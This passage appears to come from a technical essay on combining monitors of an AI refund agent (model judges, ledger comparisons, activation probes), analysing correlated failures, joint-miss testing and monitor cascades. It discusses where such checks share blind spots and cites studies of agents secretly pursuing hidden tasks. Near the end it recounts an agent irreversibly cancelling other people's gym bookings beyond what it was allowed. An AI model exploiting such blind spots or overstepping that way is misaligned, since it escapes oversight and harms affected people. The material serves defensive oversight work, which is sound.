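In the invented case, suppose these two checks flag a run and the ledger comparison passes it. If the checks are conditionally independent, the probability that the run is bad is about 63%. But if half of the internal check's false alarms occur on runs that the judge also flags wrongly, both checks flag 0.5% of good runs instead of 0.05%, and the probability falls to about 15%. An operator who treated the two flags as independent evidence would then greatly overestimate the probability that the run was bad.

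### What an operator can claim without knowing the overlap

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, set out limits on how much two lines of evidence can support each other. They define doubt as the probability that a claim is false. If the lines of evidence are independent, their doubts multiply. For example, if testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automatic analysis of the code gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. Their product is 0.5%, so the two together give 99.5% confidence. If one line covers only concerns that the other already covers, the two together give no more confidence than the stronger one alone, here 95%.

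The same limit applies to the refund agent. The outcome check, the best of its three layers, passes 2,000 of the 10,000 bad runs. In the worst case, the other two layers also pass all 2,000, and about 1 in 460 of the runs that pass every layer is bad. With the outcome check alone, the rate would be 1 in 486. The rate is slightly higher with all three layers because the extra false alarms remove some good runs from those that pass. An operator with no evidence about dependence between the layers therefore can't rule out that the output and internal checks add nothing to the outcome check.

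Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest multiplying the combined confidence by the assessor's confidence that the evidence is diverse and sufficient. With 90% confidence in that, the 99.5% becomes 89.5%, lower than the 95% from testing alone. This is too harsh if overlap is the only worry, since complete overlap would still leave the 95%. But the assessor has to write down a number for independence, which people otherwise tend to assume.

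### Multi-legged safety arguments

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. The safety case for the software in the main protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used two separate lines of argument. Engineers call this a multi-legged argument, and each leg consists of evidence and the assumptions that connect it to the claim. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives a tentative mathematical account of when a second leg helps.

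Their example of a single leg is a test in which a protection system handles 4,603 demands without failing. If the test conditions represent real use, this supports 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands. Now suppose the engineer is only 99% sure that the conditions are representative. Assuming cautiously that the claim is false whenever the assumption is, the doubt about the claim nearly doubles, from 1% to 2%. More generally, if α is the doubt that remains when the assumption is true and p is the probability that the assumption is false:

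doubt from one leg = α(1 − p) + p

More testing reduces α but not p, so the doubt can never fall below p. For the refund agent, judging another 100,000 reports against the policy document wouldn't make the document more likely to be correct.

A second leg with a different assumption can get past this limit. Let r be the probability that both assumptions are false. If two sound legs justify no more confidence than one, which is another cautious choice, the doubt becomes α(1 − r) + r. Bloomfield and Littlewood set α and p at 10%, so that one leg gives 81% confidence, and then vary r:

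| Probability that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (the value under independence) | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

If the assumptions always fail together, the second leg adds no confidence. The 90% ceiling comes from cautiously allowing that the claim may be false even when both legs are sound. If the claim were certain whenever both legs were sound, two independent legs would give 97.2%, but the paper calls that assumption perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

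Using a different kind of evidence can help more than repeating the same kind. Bloomfield and Littlewood combined the test with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, again giving each assumption a 10% chance of being false. Confidence reached 98.1%, compared with 81% for the test alone and 90% for the proof alone. That figure holds only if the two assumptions are independent, and Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that they would be in practice. An engineer who discovers that the tests misrepresented real use has reason to suspect that the team also misunderstood other things, including the specification.

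They also mention a study of physicists' estimates of constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists overestimated how accurate their estimates were, even though many different people had checked the work. A company has no reason to expect less overconfidence if one small team writes the refund policy, the judge's instructions and the list of permitted changes.

### When a second leg lowers confidence

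Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied the combination of testing and proof in more detail. The test depends on an oracle, which decides whether each result is correct, and the proof depends on the written specification. Engineers usually judge test results by that same specification, so an error in it makes an error in the oracle more likely.

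They built a probability model of how these parts depend on each other and calculated the doubt that remains if about 4,600 tests find no failures and the proof succeeds. In one set of examples, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the evidence stays the same while the dependence between specification errors and oracle errors changes. If the oracle is always correct when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt is 0.022%. If the oracle is always wrong in those cases, the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as much.

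Under other assumptions, the second leg reduces doubt as expected. In one example, testing and proof each leave 12% doubt alone, and together they leave 4.5%. Combining them helps, but it leaves much more doubt than the roughly 1.4% (12% of 12%) that would remain if they were independent.

Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which a successful proof reduces confidence:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
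|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful proof | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

The proof lowers the doubt when it is the only evidence, but adding it to the tests raises the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%. The odds formula helps explain why. In this example, only about 1% of programs are free of faults when the specification is correct, so a successful proof against a correct specification is rare. Littlewood and Wright assume that any program will pass a proof against an incorrect specification. A successful proof is therefore more than 100 times as probable if the specification is incorrect. The proof raises the probability of an incorrect specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%, and an incorrect specification makes an unreliable program more likely.

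Littlewood and Wright found this case by a numerical search. They acknowledge that some of its numbers may not match what any real expert believes, and that their cautious assumptions may be partly responsible for it. Their results show that the case can happen but don't measure how often it does. They also looked for the reverse case, in which adding clean tests to a successful proof lowers confidence, and didn't find one.

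In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse a related effect in which unanimous evidence reduces confidence because it suggests that the whole evidence-gathering process has failed. Their examples include archaeological finds, legal evidence and cryptographers' tests for prime numbers. They find that even a surprisingly low rate of such failures makes high confidence very hard to achieve.

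The refund operator could see this effect in a streak of perfect results. In the invented case without a blind spot, about 91% of runs pass all three layers, and most of the rest are good runs that set off false alarms. The chance that 100 consecutive runs produce no flag is therefore about 1 in 9,300. If there was also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a software fault had made every check return a pass, then after 100 clean runs the fault is about nine times as likely as a lucky streak, and the probability that the checks are broken is roughly 90%. The operator can settle the question by sending through a run with a planted error.

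### When the written requirement is wrong

Suppose a company overcharges a customer by 14 on a bill of 40. It intends to refund only the 14, but its written policy tells the agent to refund the full charge. The agent refunds 40 and reports a refund of 40, the ledger contains exactly that entry, and the agent conceals nothing. All three layers correctly pass the run, because every stated claim holds for it.

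The odds formula can't correct for a faulty policy, because the 1% prior and all three miss rates cover only runs that break the stated claims. The final 1 in 3,800 therefore covers only those runs too. If the policy is wrong for one ticket in ten, a tenth of the refunds will be wrong no matter how many layers agree, and better checks will only make the agent follow the faulty policy more reliably.

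Engineers distinguish verification, checking whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, checking whether those requirements are right. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that of the two, only verification can in principle be perfectly accurate. They say that describing a system's operating environment is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the process. Many serious failures in complex systems come from components that met their requirements but interacted in ways nobody had anticipated.

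Checking the requirement can therefore be more useful than adding another check of the agent. In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby model a program whose specification might be wrong, using numbers they admit they "plucked from the air". In their model, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time. If the engineers first assess whether the specification is clear enough to test against, and go ahead only when they have high confidence in it, the figure falls to 13%. The refund operator could ask someone in finance who hasn't read the written policy to decide what the company owes on 50 past tickets, then compare those amounts with what the policy would have paid.

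## Testing whether the layers fail independently

To find out whether the layers miss the same failures, an operator has to test them on the same bad runs. In the 1980s, software engineers ran a similar test on separately written programs and found that the programs' failures overlapped heavily.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, every version runs on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three versions fail independently, each once in a thousand runs, two or more will fail together about three times in a million runs. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the method to 1978 and says that people are experimenting with multiple versions again because language models make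 them cheap to write.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

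Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed about 700 times in the million tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed on two of those tests. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, only about 126 tests would have had more than one failure.

Several programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer stores numbers with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused any of the shared mistakes. Attending the same university doesn't explain them either, since in their preliminary analysis every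 shared fault involved versions from both universities.

Voting still helped. A majority vote of three versions failed on about 40 tests in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, it would have failed on about one in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that results varied a lot around this average, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

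Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programming languages, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs.

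Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. Their strongest evidence was a later analysis by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. It used 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. All of these experiments used student programmers, so they don't show how much failures would overlap in programs written by professionals.

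### Why separate work doesn't produce independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how versions could fail together even if their programmers never communicated. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on a given input. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

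probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the figure that independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the true figure is almost always higher. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

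The effect can be much larger when a few inputs are very hard. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, every program handles 99% of the inputs correctly, and the rest vary in difficulty. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and two fail together 0.37% of the time, over 100 times the rate that independence predicts. Once one has failed, the other fails about 64% of the time, because the first failure means that the input is a hard one. In a hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee, getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, rather than the five that the independence formula gives.

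An operator's check fails when it misses a bad run. Suppose half of bad runs contain crude errors and half contain subtle ones, and two separately built judges each miss 5% of the crude errors and 35% of the subtle ones. Each judge misses 20% of bad runs overall, so if their misses were fully independent, both would miss 4% of bad runs. If their misses are independent only within each kind of error, both miss 0.25% of the crude errors and 12.25% of the subtle ones, or 6.25% of all bad runs.

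### When different methods do better

Separate work by similar methods tends to leave the same inputs hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by deliberately different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

probability that both fail = average of θ for A × average of θ for B + covariance

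The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. A and B then fail together less often than two independent versions would. For example, suppose one of the judges above is paired with a ledger comparison that misses 35% of the crude errors and only 5% of the subtle ones. Each check misses 20% of bad runs, but only 1.75% of bad runs get past both.

This result is the best theoretical argument for using three kinds of evidence instead of three judges. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that it also applies to redundant systems other than software. But Littlewood and colleagues say that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They are equally cautious about systems whose parts work on different principles, such as aircraft instruments that measure altitude in different ways, because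 design mistakes in those parts can still coincide. The three layers also work on different principles, so an operator still has to measure how much their failures overlap.

A very different check can also be so weak that it helps less than a similar one. A probe that missed 90% of the crude errors and 30% of the subtle ones would have little in common with the first judge, but the two together would still miss 7.5% of bad runs. Using a second similar judge instead of the probe would lower that to 6.25%.

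### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
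|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Comparing the overlap with random guessing overstates how related the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them. But the overlap matters to an operator whatever its cause. Two of the models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

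Choosing models from different companies reduces the overlap only a little. On HuggingFace, sharing a company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. On Helm, the same-company difference was only 2.2 points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for company and architecture, so replacing a weak judge with a strong one may reduce misses but increase the overlap among those that remain.

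These figures cover only cases where both models are wrong and don't show how often that happens. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that reflects both how often models fail together and how often they give the same wrong answer. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers per question for each pair of models. Among pairings with at least one wrong answer, the measure is the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. If 20 pairings included a wrong answer and both models gave the same wrong answer in 5 of them, the score would be 25%. Repeating the questions is worth copying, because a model judge may miss a bad run once and catch it the next time.

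Shared errors directly affect a judge that works out its own answer and passes any answer that matches. Kim and colleagues tested this by using the most accurate model from each company on Helm as a judge. Every judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions that it got wrong. For example, if a judge also gets wrong half of the questions that an agent gets wrong, and their answers match in 60% of those cases, as on Helm, it would pass 30% of the agent's wrong answers. It would pass about 17% if its errors were random. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of judge and judged model separately.

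They also simulated a job market to see how far extra models help. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but with language models around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every shared rejection was an error, but the firms' decisions were clearly far from independent.

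### What ties the layers together

Choosing a judge from another model family does little about the other connections between an operator's checks, and the model family can matter in more than one layer. If a judge labels the runs used to train a probe, the probe learns to pass what the judge passes. Bloomfield and Rushby envisage AI-based guards that are themselves guarded, with conventionally engineered guards at the end of the chain. A ledger comparison written as ordinary code can be that last guard, as long as no language model writes its list of permitted changes.

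The list of permitted changes often comes from the same specification as the judge's instructions. Writing the two separately helps only if different people write them. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment that used three specifications in three languages, all by the same author, and call the specifications' independence "syntactic only". In another project, the engineers wrote two independent specifications and compared them before anyone wrote code, which exposed errors that they could then repair. The refund operator could have one person write the judge's instructions and another write the list of permitted changes, then resolve any contradictions between them.

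Shared labels can also connect the layers. If the person who labels the runs doesn't notice that a polite report has left out a payment, the judge will look accurate for passing it and the probe will learn to pass it too. If the labeller instead marks a good run as a failure, checks that correctly pass it will look wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had apparently got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and in six of those seven cases the answer key was wrong or the question had more than one correct answer. When every layer passes a run labelled as a failure, the operator should therefore check the label before counting the run as a joint miss.

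All three layers may also get their list of runs from the same log. If a run crashes before the platform logs it, no layer examines it, even if the refund went through. The operator can detect this by comparing the number of runs in the log with the number of requests in the payment service's records.

Tuning can make a good check uninformative. Suppose a judge flags 80 of 100 bad runs, and the operator adjusts the agent's instructions until those 80 no longer occur. The other 20 remain, and the judge misses all of them. Its miss rate has gone from 20% to 100% without any change to the judge. If the other checks tend to miss the same runs, they will also do worse on those that remain. Knight and Leveson avoided a similar problem by giving each program a different set of 200 acceptance tests, because a single set could have filtered out the faults the programs shared. An operator can keep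 at least one check, and one set of labelled runs, out of tuning.

### A test for joint misses

The operator can measure the combined effect of these connections by planting bad runs and counting how many get past every layer:

1. Choose one claim and list several kinds of run that would break it.
2. Produce runs of each kind on a test copy of the ledger, and confirm that each planted error took effect.
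3. Fix all thresholds and instructions, then run every layer on every run without showing any layer another's result.
4. Count the misses for each layer, for each pair of layers and for all three together.
5. Multiply the separate miss rates and compare the product with the share of runs that all three missed, both overall and for each kind.

Here is an invented result for claim B, that the ledger changed as authorised and nowhere else, with 50 runs of each kind:

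| Kind of bad run | Output misses | Outcome misses | Internals misses | Missed by all three | Expected if independent within the kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund paid twice | 10 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Unreported refund to a second account | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Refund too large | 8 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Wrong account number on the ticket | 30 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 11.5 |
| All 200 runs | 60 | 40 | 80 | 12 | 12.0 |

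The overall miss rates are 30%, 20% and 40%, as in the earlier invented case. If the layers failed independently, all three would miss in 2.4% of runs, or about 5 in 200. The operator finds 12 such joint misses, a count that independent layers would reach less than 1% of the time. Within each kind of run, however, the number of joint misses is close to what independent failures would produce. The excess appears because one kind of run is hard for every layer, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

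The operator can also use the breakdown to decide what to fix. All 12 joint misses come from tickets with the wrong account number, so comparing the account with the customer database would help more than adding another check that relies on the ticket. The operator can repeat the procedure on good runs to see whether the layers raise false alarms together.

### How many bad runs the test needs

If an operator finds no joint misses in n bad runs, the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is at most 2.4%, the operator therefore needs 3/0.024, or 125, bad runs with no joint misses. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the operator needs about 192.

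Even independent layers would usually fail this test. If the true joint miss rate is 2.4%, a sample of 125 contains three joint misses on average and has only about a 5% chance of containing none. Three joint misses would put the upper bound on the rate at about 6%. In the earlier hypothetical case, the operator could then claim only that about 1 in 1,500 runs that pass every layer is bad, instead of 1 in 3,800. A sample of 1,000 with 24 joint misses would lower the upper bound to about 3.4%.

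A sample of 125 is more useful for finding a large blind spot. These are the average numbers of joint misses if all three layers share a blind spot and keep the same separate miss rates:

| Share of bad runs in the blind spot | Joint miss rate | Joint misses in 125 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 3 |
| 1% | 3.2% | 4 |
| 5% | 6.5% | 8 |
| 15% | 15.3% | 19 |

The operator would almost certainly notice a 15% blind spot and probably notice a 5% one, but a 1% blind spot would look like chance.

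The sample also has to contain varied runs. If the ledger comparison misses a refund because a field has the wrong name, it will also miss the refunds on 50 similar tickets, and those 50 runs provide little more evidence than one.

Testing cannot practically show that a joint miss rate is very low. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption for software that must be ultra-reliable. By the 3/n rule, supporting a rate of one in a billion would take three billion bad runs without a joint miss.

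### Why planted failures may not resemble real ones

The bound applies to real bad runs only if the planted ones are representative of them. The operator chooses how many runs of each kind to plant, which affects the result. In the invented test, tickets with the wrong account make up a quarter of the bad runs, and the joint miss rate is 6%. If they made up three quarters of real bad runs, the rate would be 18%. If they made up 1 in 50, it would be about 0.5%. The operator should therefore keep the results for each kind and recalculate the total when the real mix is better known.

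Reweighting can't account for kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight program versions in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They suggest that people who write tests are likely to make the same mistakes as people who write programs. Similarly, someone who built the checks may omit from the sample the failures that the checks overlook. It helps to have someone outside the team write some of the bad runs, and to base others on past incidents.

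Planting failures to test the internal layer is especially difficult. If the operator makes a good run look bad by adding a refund to the ledger afterwards, the model did nothing wrong and its activations contain no sign of the error, so the agent has to make the bad payment itself. An operator can tell it to make the payment and hide it, but the model may then be following an instruction or playing a role, which is the same ambiguity that makes deception hard to label. A probe might detect concealment on instruction but miss concealment that nobody asked for. Altering the ticket or a tool's reply so that the agent makes the error unprompted is more realistic, but it is more likely to produce mistakes than concealment.

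Real bad runs are the best check on the planted ones, provided the operator finds them without using any of the three layers, for example through customer complaints or the bank's records. Including runs that a layer flagged would make the joint miss rate look too low, because by definition they are not joint misses. Even 20 bad runs can be informative. If all three layers passed 5 of 20 found through complaints, the joint miss rate for runs of that sort is probably above 10%, and an operator who had been relying on an estimate of 2.4% should stop using it.

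## Running the layers together and handling disagreement

An operator with several working checks still has to decide which runs each check covers, how many flags should stop a run, and whether to stop it before or after the money moves. These decisions trade misses against false alarms, and some also add cost or delay.

### How many flags should stop a run

Take the invented error rates used earlier: the output, outcome and internal checks miss 30%, 20% and 40% of bad runs and raise false alarms on 5%, 2% and 1% of good ones. If 10,000 of a million runs are bad and the layers fail independently, the possible rules give these results:

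| Rule | Bad runs missed | Good runs stopped | Share of stopped runs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if any layer flags | 240 | 77,500 | 11% |
| Stop if at least two flag | 2,120 | 1,660 | 83% |
| Stop only if all three flag | 6,640 | 10 | Over 99% |
| Use the outcome check alone | 2,000 | 19,800 | 29% |

The two-flag rule misses about as many bad runs as the outcome check alone and stops only a twelfth as many good ones. But it could have passed the run in Bosch's example, where the ledger comparison might have been the only check to flag a problem. Counting flags makes sense when every check tests the same claim. For claim B, only the ledger comparison directly examines what changed, so its flag should be enough to stop a payment.

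Stopping on any flag catches the most bad runs, but it also interrupts nearly 8% of good ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to a stopped run. Holding a refund for a few hours for review is a nuisance, but refusing it would be unfair to the customer. A sensible compromise is to let any single flag trigger an easily reversed response, such as a hold, and to suspend the agent only after several flags or one that a person has confirmed.

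### Cheap checks first

In a cascade, a cheap check examines every run and sends only some to a more expensive check. The average cost per run is the cost of the first check plus the cost of the second multiplied by the share of runs sent to it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes cascades that Anthropic built to detect conversations in which Claude gives harmful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. A later version replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute, and passed on 5.5% of traffic. This lowers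 the total to about 0.055, which matches the paper's reported reduction of roughly eightfold from the earlier version.

The disadvantage is that any run the first check passes never reaches the second. Suppose a probe flags 90% of bad runs and 20% of good ones, and the flagged runs go to the invented judge that misses 20% of bad runs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If their errors are independent, the judge reads only 21% of runs, and false alarms fall from 10% to 2% of good runs. However, the miss rate rises from 20% to 28%, because the probe misses 10% of bad runs and the judge never reads them. The first check should have a low threshold, because the second can correct its false alarms but not its misses.

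A cascade also makes overlap harder to measure, because the judge does not score the runs that the probe passed. The operator can put a random 1% of those runs through every check. With a million runs, this would add about 7,900 judgments and cover about 10 of the 1,000 bad runs that the probe let through.

For the refund agent, the ledger comparison is ordinary code that takes little compute, so it should run every time. The judge and the human reviewers are the checks to ration. Running the ledger comparison only when a probe reading is high would save almost nothing, and in Bosch's example a low reading would have kept it from finding either extra refund.

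### What measured cascades gained

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, combined their probe for high-stakes conversations with language models that read the text. A conversation is high-stakes if its context is risky, whether or not the AI behaves badly. They ranked conversations by probe score, sent those nearest the median to the language model, and averaged the two scores. When the language model was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, sending it 40% of conversations worked as well as using it alone on all of them. A small Gemma model also improved the result, even though it did worse than the probe on its own.

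None of the combinations beat the best performance of the strongest text monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the text monitors could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

An operator shouldn't copy the median rule. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was near the boundary between the two groups. If only 1% of refund runs are bad, the median run is an ordinary good one, and the rule would send the judge the runs that least need review. Sending runs that score near or above the probe's threshold would be better.

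Google DeepMind's cascade sets two thresholds on a probe's score. It passes inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports a test of the cascade on requests for help with cyberattacks, using only the user's input. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on every input. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

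The probe and Flash had different weaknesses. The probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Flash. On attacks buried in very long prompts, the probe missed 3% and Flash 6%. Flash also flagged 14% of short, harmless security questions, twice the probe's rate. But sending more cases to the language model eventually made the cascade worse. The best thresholds also depend on how errors are weighted. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, so a refund operator who worries more about misses would choose different thresholds.

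Widening the uncertain band generally reduces misses and requires more computation, but the effect can be small. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared a narrow band with one three times as wide. On four test sets, accuracy (F1 score) changed by only a few thousandths. On a fifth, which covered toxic language, the wider band sent most texts to the last stage, and the delay rose from 59 to 75 milliseconds.

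Anthropic's results are the best evidence that internal and text-based signals can improve each other. On about 7,000 exchanges in which testers tried to obtain harmful answers, a probe combined with a small text classifier let fewer harmful answers through than two text classifiers combined, even though the second pair used more compute. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the small classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, which fits Littlewood and Miller's argument that different methods tend to share fewer failures. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier, so the tuning probably matters little for that pair.

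They also had people attack each complete system. A serious failure here means that an attack method extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures found | Test queries | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
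| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cost clearly fell by a large amount. The evidence for better protection is weaker because it rests on a single failure in the last system. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The last system also refused slightly more live traffic than the cascade without a probe.

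These studies concern what people ask a model or what it tells them, whereas the refund operator needs to know whether an agent has exceeded its instructions. *Telling FIBS* comes closer to that question. It gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secretly instructed them to do a second one. After each tool call, a probe scored the agent's activations on a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The paper compared the probes with a text monitor, a language model that read the agent's actions. At a 1% false alarm rate, the share of steps flagged after the hidden task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B than for the text monitor. The paper didn't combine the two signals, so the result doesn't show what a text monitor would add to the probe. The agents were also following instructions, and an agent that oversteps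 without being told to might have different activations.

### HALO and the problem with averages

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-layer design called HALO for companies that use AI on documents such as insurance claims. HALO limits the model to approved sources, restricts what it can do, checks its answers, withholds doubtful ones, logs everything, and watches for a decline in quality. All of the paper's authors work at FlowX.AI, which sells the underlying product. The insurance case study, including its fall in the hallucination rate from 0.28 to 0.08, is hypothetical.

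The actual experiment covers two checks, using a small reimplementation instead of the company's product. One check matches figures and phrases in the answer against the source document, and the other is a model judge. Both are output checks, so the experiment provides no evidence about combining output with outcome or internals. On 2,700 answers that people had labelled for unsupported statements, it found:

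| Check | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Source matching | 0.640 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.846 |
| Average of matching and Claude | 0.841 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.843 |
| Average of matching and GPT | 0.837 |

Răduță and colleagues report that averaging in the weaker check slightly lowered the AUROC but raised average precision by about 0.01. They suggest learned weights, or a rule that withholds an answer if either check rejects it. They also describe the share of errors that escape HALO as the product of the layers' miss rates. That holds only if the layers fail independently, which the experiment did not test.

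Averaging worked for Anthropic because the two scores were similarly strong estimates of the same property, and their errors differed. The refund agent's three layers don't meet those conditions. Suppose Bosch's run gets suspicion scores of 0.10 from the judge, 0.95 from the ledger comparison and 0.10 from the probe. The average is 0.38, so a system that stops runs above 0.50 would let it through. The ledger comparison is direct evidence of unauthorised payments, but the two low scores, which are irrelevant to that evidence, would pull the average below the threshold.

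The same thing can happen within a single check. In HALO's example, an extracted amount scores 0.30 for appearing in the document, 0.40 for appearing beside the right label, and 0.15 each for a valid format and a plausible size. If an agent copied the account balance instead of the charge, the figure could still score 0.60, because only the label test would fail. An operator can average scores to decide which runs a reviewer reads first, but some failures should stop a run regardless of the average.

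### Before, during or after the action

Qi and colleagues place checks at every stage of an agent's work, from filters on incoming material to permission gates on tool calls and anomaly detection afterwards. The available evidence depends on the stage. Before a refund is issued, there is no outcome to examine, so the operator can use only the agent's output and internal signals. Comparing the request with the list of permitted changes takes almost no time, but waiting for a judge delays every refund that needs one.

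A check that runs before an action can do more than allow or block it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, propose that the software around an agent could also add controls, ask for a revised plan, send the decision to a person, or switch to a safe fallback. If the refund agent requested a payment to a second account, the software could ask which ticket authorised it. The proposal is untested, but its range of responses suits checks whose flags are usually false alarms.

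Checks can also run while the agent works. Anthropic's system scores a reply as Claude writes it and can cut it off partway. It smooths the probe's score over neighbouring tokens, so one odd token doesn't stop a harmless answer. A probe or judge that ran after each tool call could have stopped Bosch's agent between the first refund and the second. The operator would then have had to finish the job, because the customer would have been paid but might not have received a message.

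Checking afterwards causes no delay and allows a full comparison of the ledger, but the harm may be permanent. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian user who asked an agent to move him up a gym waitlist. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's places and removed the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately told it to undo this, but it couldn't. The refund operator can avoid permanent harm by holding the money until the comparison has run.

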